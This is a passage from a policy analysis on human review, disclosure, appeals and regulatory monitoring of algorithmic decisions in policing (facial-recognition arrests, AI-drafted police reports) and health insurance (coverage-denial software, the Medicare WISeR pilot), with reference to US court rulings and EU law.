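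Even a correct match can lead police to the wrong person. In another Florida case, a man trying to arrange sex sent photos to police posing as children online. Facial recognition correctly identified the person in the photos as Nick, a supermarket manager. But the sender had taken the photos from the internet to impersonate him, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). Nick spent a night in jail, had to live apart from his young children, and lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees before prosecutors dropped the case.

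Police could have made the same mistake with a perfect algorithm or a careful human examiner, because the photo showed whose face it was but nobody had established who sent it. The Fargo ID raises a similar problem, since matching a person to the photo on a fake ID cannot prove who carried the ID.

The Eurasia Review opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes that police test for corroboration by ignoring the algorithm's suggestion and asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the crime. Gatlin's lineup fails this test because the victim saw his photo only as a result of the search. The article points out that live facial recognition calls for a different check, because police already know whom they want and the officer mainly has to establish whether the person on the street is that individual. Officers questioning Shaun Thompson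 had reason to stop once they doubted that he was the person they wanted.

### Detroit's settlement

The most detailed rules on corroboration come from Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested over a watch theft. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and did not admit liability. Police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They also need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a lineup, according to ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*.

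Detroit also had to review every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. If officers relied only on a match, or on a match and a lineup, police must tell the prosecutor, who can then tell the defence. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years (ACLU, 2024), so its terms could lose their legal force in 2028 unless the city or the state adopts them permanently.

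Detroit's earlier experience shows why the ban on lineups was necessary. The department told Michigan Public that it wrote a policy with three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). Police could use a match only as a tip and never as the sole basis for an arrest. The Detroit newspaper Metro Times reports that they still arrested two more people on false matches under the newer policies. A rule against relying "solely" on a match still lets police make an arrest by adding one weak piece of evidence, and a lineup is the easiest one to get.

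### The Kentucky ruling

On November 6, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in *Osorio v. Kilmer* that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial gives the fullest account of the case in *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*.

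In August 2024, a man with a fake Texas driving licence tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the man's image through facial recognition, which returned an old police photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. In his sworn complaint, Kilmer wrote that he had found the photo with investigative tools and that the two men matched. He did not mention facial recognition. Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, spent 15 days in custody in January 2025. Prosecutors dropped the case in May after he showed that he had been at work there when the man presented the cheque.

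Kilmer asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to end the lawsuit by granting him qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. He argued that no earlier case had declared it unconstitutional to rely on facial recognition alone. Meredith replied that some violations are obvious even without a precedent. He imagined a detective who walks down the street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank, and then tells a judge that he used investigative tools. Meredith wrote that the software is probably more reliable than the toy, but that trusting it without question is not very different in principle.

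The ruling is narrow. Meredith had to accept Osorio's allegations as true at this stage, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still win immunity once both sides have produced evidence. Other courts do not have to follow the decision. It also rests partly on what Kilmer left out of his complaint and on photos in which the two men looked clearly different. A detective who told the judge about a close match and still got a warrant would be in a stronger position. This is why it matters so much in the Fargo case whether Heck disclosed how he had identified Lipps.

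Kilmer's department already had a policy that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. The model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet has a similar rule. Officers can ignore such a policy with few consequences if nobody outside the department enforces it, so the prospect of paying damages may change police conduct more than the policy did. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

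### A draft rule on human review

A rule on review could contain the following six duties.

1. Reviewers must have the full case file, and must record a provisional decision before they see the system's score or recommendation.
2. The deployer must log the time that reviewers spend on each case. If a reviewer refuses care in less than the minimum time set by the regulator for that type of case, the refusal has no effect until a second reviewer confirms it.
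3. Reviewers may reject the system's output without a supervisor's permission. The deployer must keep their written reasons and may not set targets for agreement with the system.
4. Police may not arrest a person, or apply for an arrest warrant, because of a facial recognition match unless evidence independent of the match links that person to the offence. A witness identification that results from the match does not count. Any warrant application must disclose the search and include the image that police submitted.
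5. The deployer must mix cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and measure how many they catch.
6. The deployer must publish, every quarter, how often reviewers rejected the system's output and how many of the planted errors they caught.

The first duty needs adjusting for facial recognition, because an examiner cannot judge a candidate before the software has produced one. The examiner could instead compare the photos without seeing the software's similarity scores or ranking.

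A minimum review time would stop reviewers from signing decisions in batches. It is a crude tool, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it and some cases are simple. A regulator can set a sensible minimum by timing careful reviewers on a sample of cases. The minimum should apply only to refusals.

Reviewers need explicit authority to disagree with a system because their employers sometimes discourage it. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition system matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man it had banned. Killinger had several forms of identification in a name other than the banned man's, but a sergeant told the officer to arrest him and check his fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

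A Reno detective later watched body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that he was not the man police had arrested. A rule should produce reviewers like her, but the department ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to court records cited in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. If, as alleged, UnitedHealth managers disciplined staff for departing from the software's predicted length of stay, the ban on agreement targets would cover that conduct too.

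Police are most likely to resist the duty to corroborate, and they have some reason to. If a clear image of a robber produces one strong match and no other lead, detectives may need the suspect's phone records, and a court may deny access because a match alone does not establish probable cause. Some guilty people will escape arrest for longer. But investigators can do a lot without a warrant, such as calling an employer or asking the suspect for an alibi. In Osorio's case, a call to his employer might have been enough.

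Airports already test their screeners with X-ray software that inserts pictures of weapons into the images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. An insurer could test its reviewers the same way, by mixing old denials that independent doctors had judged wrong into their cases, as long as the results never reached a real patient's account.

Suppose an insurer plants 200 such cases among 20,000 denials in a quarter and its reviewers catch 150. Their true detection rate is probably between 69 and 81 percent. That range is narrow enough to judge the team, but if there are seven reviewers, each would see fewer than 30 planted cases, too few to rank individuals fairly.

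Without planted errors, a published override rate can mislead. A rate of 1 percent could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking it. If an independent audit found that 8 percent of the software's proposed denials were wrong, reviewers who overrode 1 percent would have caught at most one error in eight. A high rate is ambiguous too, because a company could raise it by making its software propose absurd denials for its doctors to reject.

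Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, doubts that such rules can work well enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the appearance of oversight helps agencies justify flawed software. He would require an agency to show, before using the software, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. Planted errors would supply part of that evidence, and a regulator could suspend a system whose reviewers kept missing them.

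### How many reviewers the rule requires

Proper review is expensive but affordable for an insurer. Suppose an insurer makes 20,000 denials a quarter and requires reviewers to spend at least ten minutes on each. At that minimum, the reviews take about 3,300 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 480 hours a quarter after holidays and training, so the insurer needs seven reviewers. If it also sends one case in ten to a second reviewer and plants 200 test cases, it needs about 370 more hours and an eighth reviewer.

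At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, the basic review costs $25 per denial. That is little compared with a $16,000 nursing stay but too much for a $40 blood test. The insurer would have good reason to pay for the blood test without a review, which is probably the right result for the patient too.

The same minimum would have required about 50,000 hours for Cigna's 300,000 denials in two months, the work of about 156 full-time doctors. A one-minute minimum for simple coding checks would cut that to 16 doctors. Regulators should set different minimum times for different kinds of decision, and require insurers to prove that a denial involves only a coding question before they use the shorter one.

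Regulators can also use staffing to estimate review time. If an insurer reports 20,000 denials a quarter and employs two reviewers, they can spend an average of at most about three minutes on each. An inspector needs only the payroll and the number of denials, so the company cannot object that its software is a trade secret. CMS could apply the same check to the contractors that review requests in WISeR.

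For the police, even having two people check each possible match would need few staff. At the lower threshold, about 56 percent of searches of the UK's Police National Database returned a possible match, which would be roughly 14,000 a month. If two trained examiners each spent ten minutes on every match, the work would take about 4,700 hours a month, enough to occupy 29 full-time examiners nationwide. Investigating the remaining leads would take far longer, but police have to do that before an arrest anyway.

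## Giving affected people notice, reasons and an appeal

The person affected by a decision often knows something the reviewer does not. A patient knows that she lives alone at the top of two flights of stairs, and a suspect knows where he was when the crime happened. That knowledge is useful only if they get a real chance to present it.

To challenge a decision effectively, a person must know that software played a part, receive reasons specific enough to answer, have access to the record behind the decision, and reach someone who can reverse it in time. As an invented example, suppose 60 percent of patients wrongly refused care meet each condition, independently of the others. Only about 13 percent would meet all four. If everyone met one of the conditions, that share would rise to about 22 percent, so a rule that only requires notice of AI use achieves little.

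Notice that an insurer used software in a decision matters more to other patients than to the patient who receives it. She can argue that she needs care without knowing how the insurer reached its decision, but a lawyer or regulator who does not know about the software cannot ask whether it made the same mistake in other cases.

### Deadlines and reasons for coverage denials

From 2026, CMS (2024) requires Medicare Advantage plans and the public programmes for people on low incomes to answer urgent prior-authorization requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days. The seven-day limit is half the previous one for Medicare Advantage. These payers must also give the doctor or hospital a specific reason for each denial. Insurers on the federal marketplace must give reasons but do not have to meet the deadlines, and the rule does not cover self-insured employer plans.

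According to the law firm Manatt's summary, *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, CMS did not define "specific reason" but gave examples, such as citing the coverage criteria, explaining why the service is unnecessary, or stating how the documents fail to support the treatment. A doctor can do little with "not medically necessary", but if the insurer writes that the records do not show a need for daily physiotherapy, the doctor can send the therapist's notes.

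A specific reason may still not be the real one. An insurer might write that a patient no longer needs skilled nursing when the review happened only because software had predicted the stay would end that day. It could also use a language model to write a detailed reason that no reviewer considered. CMS does not require payers to disclose that software was involved, but it could ask them to disclose any prediction or recommendation the reviewer saw, which would give the patient's doctor something concrete to dispute.

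From January 2027, a new Colorado law will require companies to tell people when they use AI in consequential decisions, including healthcare decisions, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Appeal deadlines are hardest on patients already in a nursing facility. A Medicare Advantage plan must generally give them at least two days' notice before it stops paying, and they have until noon on the day before payment ends to request a fast review by an independent organisation. The reviewer is well placed to correct a mistake because it does not work for the insurer. But a sick 85-year-old may have one day to understand the notice, find the records and decide whether to risk having to pay for further care. Other appeals go first to the insurer, and to an independent reviewer only if the insurer upholds the denial.

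### How many errors appeals correct

The latest national figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

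Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115 and won about 93. Like the 90 percent figure in the Minnesota lawsuit, the 80.7 percent reversal rate covers only appealed denials, so it is a poor guide to how many of the other 885 were wrong. Missing documents may also explain some of the 93 reversals.

The next table assumes that all 93 reversals corrected real errors, and shows what follows if different shares of the unappealed denials were wrong.

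| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong (assumed) | Errors left uncorrected, per 1,000 denials | Share of all errors that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 68% |
| 10% | 89 | 51% |
| 30% | 266 | 26% |
| 60% | 531 | 15% |

Appeals correct most wrongful denials only if fewer than about one in ten unappealed denials is wrong. The best evidence on this is old. In a 2022 review of denials from one week in June 2019, HHS OIG's doctors found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that appeals reversed slightly more than 60 of every 1,000 denials that year. If 130 of every 1,000 denials were wrong, appeals corrected at most about half of the errors.

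Appeals probably leave at least half of wrongful insurance denials uncorrected, and perhaps far more, but nobody has measured this for the years since insurers expanded their use of AI. A regulator could do so by having independent doctors review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

Reversal rates are also a bad way to rank insurers. In 2024 they ranged from 51.0 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene, according to KFF. A high rate might mean careless first decisions or a fair appeals department. An insurer could also improve its score by upholding more of its denials on appeal.

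If an appeal reveals a badly chosen software setting, the insurer should also have to find the other patients it affected and reconsider their denials, whether or not they appealed.

### Telling the defence about facial recognition

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the defendant. This rule is harder to enforce for facial recognition because police often treat a match as a lead, and prosecutors do not plan to present it at trial. Many defendants may therefore never learn that a search took place.

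Francisco Arteaga learned that a face search had led police to him, but too late to benefit much. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024) describes how detectives in West New York, New Jersey, investigated an armed robbery in 2019. State investigators searched for the robber's face, found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to New York City police, who returned Arteaga's photo as a "possible match". Two store employees, one of whom had not been there during the robbery, then picked him from a set of photos.

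Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search, including the software's name and version, its error rates, any edits to the image, the full list of candidates and the source code. In June 2023 the New Jersey Appellate Division (2023), the state's intermediate appeals court, reversed a trial judge's refusal to order their disclosure. Prosecutors then said they could not supply the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. After nearly four years in jail, Arteaga pleaded guilty to get home to his children, so nobody found out whether the records would have helped him.

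Three years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court set a more limited rule in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Miles faced a murder charge over a 2021 shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in nearby footage as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. Police ran the profile photo through facial recognition, which returned Miles among other candidates. People who knew him later identified him in footage from before the shooting, but no witness named him as the shooter.

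The prosecution argued that the software was irrelevant because it was only an investigative tool. The justices unanimously disagreed and ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools police had used and how, including the original image, any edited copies and the matches. They wrote that this will be the minimum a fair trial requires in most cases.

The candidate lists show why. In one search Miles ranked eighth of ten, so the software had rated seven other images as closer matches. In the other, the top five results were all images of him. A defence lawyer could use the first list to suggest another suspect, while a prosecutor could rely on the second. The state police had no record of a search in the case, so it was unclear which system had produced the results.

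The New Jersey Supreme Court also rejected a "mechanical application" of the 13 items to every case. To get source code or other trade secrets, a defendant must show a particular need for them. Miles's own lawyer said he did not know how helpful the code would be. This seems a sensible limit, because most errors come from a poor image, a low threshold or a careless operator, and the basic records can reveal all three.

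Knapp (2026) reports in *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* that the ACLU of New Jersey called the decision one of the first of its kind from a state high court. The decision binds only New Jersey courts, and it leaves a serious gap because the trial judge must decide what happens if prosecutors cannot produce the records. In 2024 a public defender said that prosecutors were still not supplying the material that Arteaga's case had required, according to a New Jersey Monitor article republished by Route Fifty. Judges could give prosecutors a strong reason to comply by excluding witness identifications that followed an undisclosed search.

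### How software drafts a police report

Disclosure is harder when software has helped to write the evidence. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson explains in FlaglerLive's *AI-Written Police Reports Raise Concerns* that report-drafting tools pass a transcript of body-camera audio to a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely words. The drafts therefore miss whatever happened silently, and may present what someone said as what happened. If an officer shouts "stop resisting", for example, the draft might state that the person resisted.

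The makers promise faster, more accurate and more complete reports, and police departments argue that officers remain responsible for them. In *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, a lawyer for Arizona's state police told Pereira and Watts that troopers must complete training, check each draft against the footage and other evidence, and correct any errors. A supervisor then reviews the report. Paperwork takes officers away from other work, and officers writing from memory at the end of a shift make mistakes too.

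The evidence for these benefits is weak so far. Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) describes research in which 92 senior officers could not reliably tell which reports AI had helped to write. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. The difference was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin, and it reflects only perceived accuracy. The ACLU, which opposes the technology, concluded in 2024 that the tools did not save officers time.

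Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, warned colleagues that an officer who has seen dozens of good AI drafts may stop reading them closely, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026). He told chiefs they should be able to prove how each report was created, since the officer will have to defend it in court.

### What Utah, California and other states require

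Utah acted first with the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180. The law requires a disclaimer on any police report that contains AI-generated text, and the report's author must certify that they read and reviewed it for accuracy.

Under California's SB 524, as published by FindLaw, a police report written with AI must name each AI program used, and the officer must sign it to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, and must record who used the software and which footage the draft was based on. A bill in Virginia would require more.

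| | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 | Virginia HB 1294 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the report | Yes | Yes, naming the program | Yes, marking the AI text where feasible |
| Officer's certification | Has reviewed it for accuracy | Facts are true and correct | Has reviewed it for accuracy |
| First draft kept | Not required | Yes | Yes |
| Log of later changes | Not required | Not required | Yes |
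| AI use in the wider investigation | Not covered | Not covered | Police must disclose it to the defence |

Without the software's draft, a defence lawyer has little basis for asking how a police report was changed. Suppose the software wrote that a man "moved his hand" and the final report says he "reached for his waistband", a phrase that could justify an officer's use of force. In Utah, where police need not keep the draft, the lawyer might never learn that the wording had changed. In California, the lawyer could compare the two versions but might not learn who made the change, when they made it, or whether the officer had first watched the video or talked to a supervisor. The lawyer could learn most of this from a log of changes.

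The California bill originally required an audit trail. Assembly amendments narrowed it, according to the California Legislature's staff analysis *Law enforcement agencies* (2025). An earlier analysis by the Legislature, written when the bill would still have required a record of who made changes, includes a statement that Draft One could already do everything the bill required. If so, recording edits would cost police very little.

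The law also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement. This is fair because the officer did not write it, but it may make it harder for a lawyer to present the draft as an earlier account that contradicts the officer's testimony. California's definition covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or dictation, so it may not cover an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot. A federal judge questioned the credibility of immigration agents in Chicago after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT for a use-of-force report, according to Police1.

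Labelling a police report as AI-assisted can also hurt the prosecution if the source material is not attached. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026) covers the Arizona drink-driving case in which a court commissioner released the driver. The trooper had reported a speed of over 100 miles per hour, the smell of alcohol and open containers in the car. According to the label, Truleo's software had helped write the report from the officer's own account, but that account was not attached. The commissioner therefore had reason to doubt the report but could not check it against the account. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

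Local prosecutors responded by drafting a fuller disclosure, according to ABC15. Officers would affirm that they had used AI only for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity. An officer who used software that builds the narrative from a recording could hardly sign that honestly. Attaching the first draft would be simpler and more informative than any such statement.

Few states have followed California and Utah. In July 2026, the Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* named only those two as having laws on AI-written reports. In February, Virginia's House carried its bill over to the next session, according to VPAP's *HB1294* (2026). The Utah Legislature's proposed *S.B. 205* would extend the disclaimer to reports made with other kinds of AI. New York lawmakers were still considering rules for police use of AI on November 30, when defence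 lawyers warned that undisclosed AI could threaten civil rights, according to Wooten's *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Some police departments have avoided the problem. The San Diego Police Department told officers in December 2025 that it had authorised no AI tools for writing reports, according to Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing*.

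### The right to an explanation in Europe

EU law gives people rights to notice and an explanation that do not depend on a prosecution or an insurance appeal. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask a deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Deployers must also tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

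Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A patient could use it to ask a public payer about software that helped cut her home care, but not to ask a hospital about a sepsis alert that is high-risk only as a medical device. It gives a right to an explanation but not to an appeal, and other EU or national laws can restrict that right. It will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the duties for listed high-risk uses begin.

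Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data.

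The word "solely" seemed to exclude any decision that a person signs. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

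By the same reasoning, a length-of-stay prediction could count as an automated decision if reviewers nearly always follow it, even though a clinician signs the denial. The SCHUFA ruling concerned credit, so a court would have to extend it to coverage, and it is still unclear how strongly reviewers must rely on a score. But the judges' concern applies equally to coverage, because if only the final signature counted as the decision, neither the company that made the score nor the one that used it would have to explain it.

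In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to assess her. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. For a patient, that could mean learning that the software would have predicted ten more days of care if her record had shown that she lived alone.

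Police investigations fall under a separate EU directive instead of the GDPR. The directive restricts solely automated decisions that harm people, but it also lets governments limit access to police data to protect an investigation. British courts do not have to follow either credit ruling, because both came after the United Kingdom left the EU. The British test is now whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, which could lead to similar results if courts examine what that person did and not just whether they signed off.

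### Trade secrets and tipping off suspects

Companies object that explanations could expose trade secrets to competitors. New Jersey's association of police chiefs also objected in a brief that Miles wanted the source code of a tool that had played a minimal role and that the state would not use at trial (NJSACOP, 2025).

Most people can challenge a decision without seeing the software's code. Miles needed the images and the candidate lists, and a patient needs the prediction and the facts behind it. The Minnesota plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth staff withheld nH Predict reports as proprietary, but one patient's report would reveal very little about how the software works. If a case depends on protected details, a judge can let the defence's expert examine them under a confidentiality order. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice similarly required companies to give disputed secrets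 to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Police also sometimes agree to secrecy by contract. Some facial recognition developers make customers sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Route Fifty. A state could forbid its police to sign any contract that prevents disclosure to a court or a defendant.

The risk of tipping off suspects is a stronger objection, but it is mostly temporary. A suspect who learns of a search might flee, destroy evidence or threaten a witness. After an arrest, the suspect knows about the investigation, and the remaining risk is usually that accomplices still at large will be warned or witnesses will be threatened. Virginia prosecutors cited the safety of victims and witnesses in arguing against HB 1294, according to Citizen Portal's *Subcommittee carries HB 12 94 over to 2027 after sharp split*. A judge could address that concern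 by withholding names and addresses while still letting the defence know which software police used and what it returned.

American wiretap law offers a model for notifying people whom police investigate but never charge. Those named in a wiretap order must normally receive notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, though a judge can postpone it for good cause. A similar rule for facial recognition should cover people whom police questioned or investigated because of a match, but not everyone the software listed. If each of the roughly 25,000 monthly searches of the UK's Police National Database returned ten people (an invented figure), notifying everyone listed would mean writing to as many as 250,000 people a month, most of whom no officer had ever suspected.

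## Monitoring, payment and enforcement once a system is in use

Appeals and lawsuits uncover errors one person at a time, and usually only after someone complains. To find and correct errors that affect many people, a regulator needs its own information about how a system is working and the power to act on it.

### What a regulator needs after launch

Supervising a system already in use takes five things:

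- data on use and errors, including how many cases the system handled, what it recommended, what people decided, and how often independent checks found the decision wrong
- reports of serious incidents, with a deadline, from the deployer as well as the developer
- control over software changes, so that someone has tested the version in use
- the power to stop the system, and a plan for handling cases while it is off
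- independence from everyone who gains from the system

Independence matters most, because the other four are useful only to a regulator that is willing to use them. An agency that takes credit for a system's savings or arrests has a reason to interpret doubtful figures in the system's favor.

Error data and change control work best together. Suppose an insurer updates its software in March and the new version misses a common type of medical record. If the insurer has stored the version number with every decision, the regulator can find the affected patients in an afternoon, without anyone having to reread every denial since March.

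### Planned changes and incident reports for medical devices

Under FDA guidance, a predetermined change control plan describes the changes a developer plans to make to a medical device, explains how they will be built and tested, and assesses their risks. The developer of a sepsis alert for adults might propose to retrain its model every year, and to release the new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one without more false alerts. Extending the alert to children would go beyond the device's intended use and need a new review.

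This arrangement lets developers improve their products without waiting, and it sets the pass mark before anyone has a poor result to defend. But developers test each update themselves, so the FDA may not learn that a company ignored its plan until it inspects the company or something goes wrong. A hospital can also change its own alert threshold, which can affect patients as much as an update does.

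Once a device is in use, developers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days of learning about them, or within five working days if they need to act urgently to prevent serious harm. Hospitals must tell both the FDA and the developer about deaths that a device may have caused, and must tell the developer about serious injuries. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database.

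This system works for an infusion pump that delivers ten times the right dose, because staff can see what went wrong, but it works badly for prediction software. When a sepsis alert does not go off and a patient dies, the death looks like the result of the illness, so staff may never suspect the software. Even if they do, one missed case does not prove a malfunction, since every alert misses some cases.

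A regulator therefore needs error rates as well as incident reports. Suppose a hospital treats 200 sepsis patients a year and its alert catches 60 percent of them. The laboratory then changes how it records a test result, and the share falls to 45 percent. The alert will miss 30 more patients a year, and nobody would report any of these misses as an incident. The hospital would need about 85 cases, or five months of data, to have a good chance of distinguishing the drop from bad luck. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their figures could do so in about two weeks.

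These FDA duties do not apply to insurers' coverage software, because it is not a medical device. An insurer can replace the model behind its denials without telling the agency, and if a faulty update causes a patient to lose rehabilitation, the case does not appear in the device database.

### Monitoring and incident duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will cover more kinds of software. Once the duties for high-risk systems begin, Article 72 will require developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers will have to watch for problems and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If they find a serious risk, they will have to suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities.

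Article 73 normally requires developers to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest after a false face match could count. This makes the duty much more useful in policing than one limited to injuries. For medical devices, developers will report injuries under the separate device rules and use Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.

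Police have more freedom to withhold information about problems. They may omit sensitive operational data from what they send to a developer. This protects investigations, but the developer cannot investigate a false match without knowing which image caused it. A confidential report to the national authority would solve most of this problem.

The Act's approach to software changes resembles the FDA's. A developer that substantially modifies a high-risk system must assess it again, unless the original assessment described the change.

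Authorities will be able to fine developers and deployers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking most high-risk duties. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so a police force in one member state might face a large fine for conduct that would bring no fine in another.

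### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR, the US government's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization, tests all five needs. CMS wrote the pilot's rules, hired the companies that review requests, and monitors their work. A lawsuit has made many of the pilot's internal records public.

CMS created the pilot to reduce waste and fraud in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required approval in advance. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. One example is skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds. Medicare's spending on them had risen nearly 700 percent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*.

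CMS also had evidence that requiring approval reduces spending. After Medicare began requiring approval for some hospital outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, its spending on five of them fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. Research on other payers has found similar effects. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organisation, concluded that prior authorization reliably reduces use of the services it targets.

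The pilot is nonetheless poorly suited to curbing the surge in skin substitutes. WISeR covers them only in regions that have a local coverage policy for them, and the most common service on its list is an epidural steroid injection for back pain. CMS can act more directly because it sets the price, and a lower price removes the reason to overuse a product without making patients wait for approval. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* lists changes to what Medicare pays for skin substitutes among the administration's other measures.

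WISeR covers 13 services in six states, with one company for each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. Technical problems delayed the first reviews until January 15, 2026, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). A doctor may treat a patient without asking for approval first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

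The main safeguard is that a licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several others. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment from a company or remove it from the pilot.

CMS tried to leave out services where a delay would endanger the patient. It also exempts doctors who have submitted at least ten requests and had 90 percent approved. Companies may lower that threshold but not raise it.

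### How much a refusal earns

CMS pays each company a share of the money that Medicare saves when the company refuses a service. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the share at 25 percent for every service and region. The American Hospital Association gave a lower figure of 10 to 20 percent in a letter to CMS, according to HFMA, an association for healthcare finance managers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which sued for the records, alleged that the share was up to 20 percent, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, so the lower figures may describe an earlier version.

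To calculate a payment, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on a visit involving that service in the region, discounts it for claims Medicare would have refused anyway, applies the 25 percent rate, and adjusts for quality. A company with a quality score of 85 percent or more keeps the full amount. A score of 60 to 84 percent reduces its payments by 5 percent, and a lower score reduces them by 10 percent.

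Ignoring the discount, the company earns nothing on a $5,000 service if it approves the request and $1,250 if it refuses and the refusal stands. With the worst quality score it still earns $1,125, so the penalty reduces the reward for refusing but doesn't remove it. At the 20 percent share that critics quoted, the company would earn $1,000 for a refusal that stands, or $900 with the worst score.

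Because the quality score applies to all of a company's payments, it is a stronger deterrent than one case suggests, but only slightly. A company that fell from the best score to the worst would still earn more overall if it had increased its paid refusals by more than about 11 percent.

CMS also withholds or takes back the payment if a doctor gets the refusal reversed. That removes the profit from the case, but it leaves the company roughly where it would have been if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of another review. To make wrong refusals unprofitable, CMS would have to charge an extra penalty for each one that a doctor or patient gets reversed:

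penalty = payment × (1 − share of wrong refusals reversed) ÷ share of wrong refusals reversed

The table applies this to the $1,250 payment, leaving out the cost of extra reviews.

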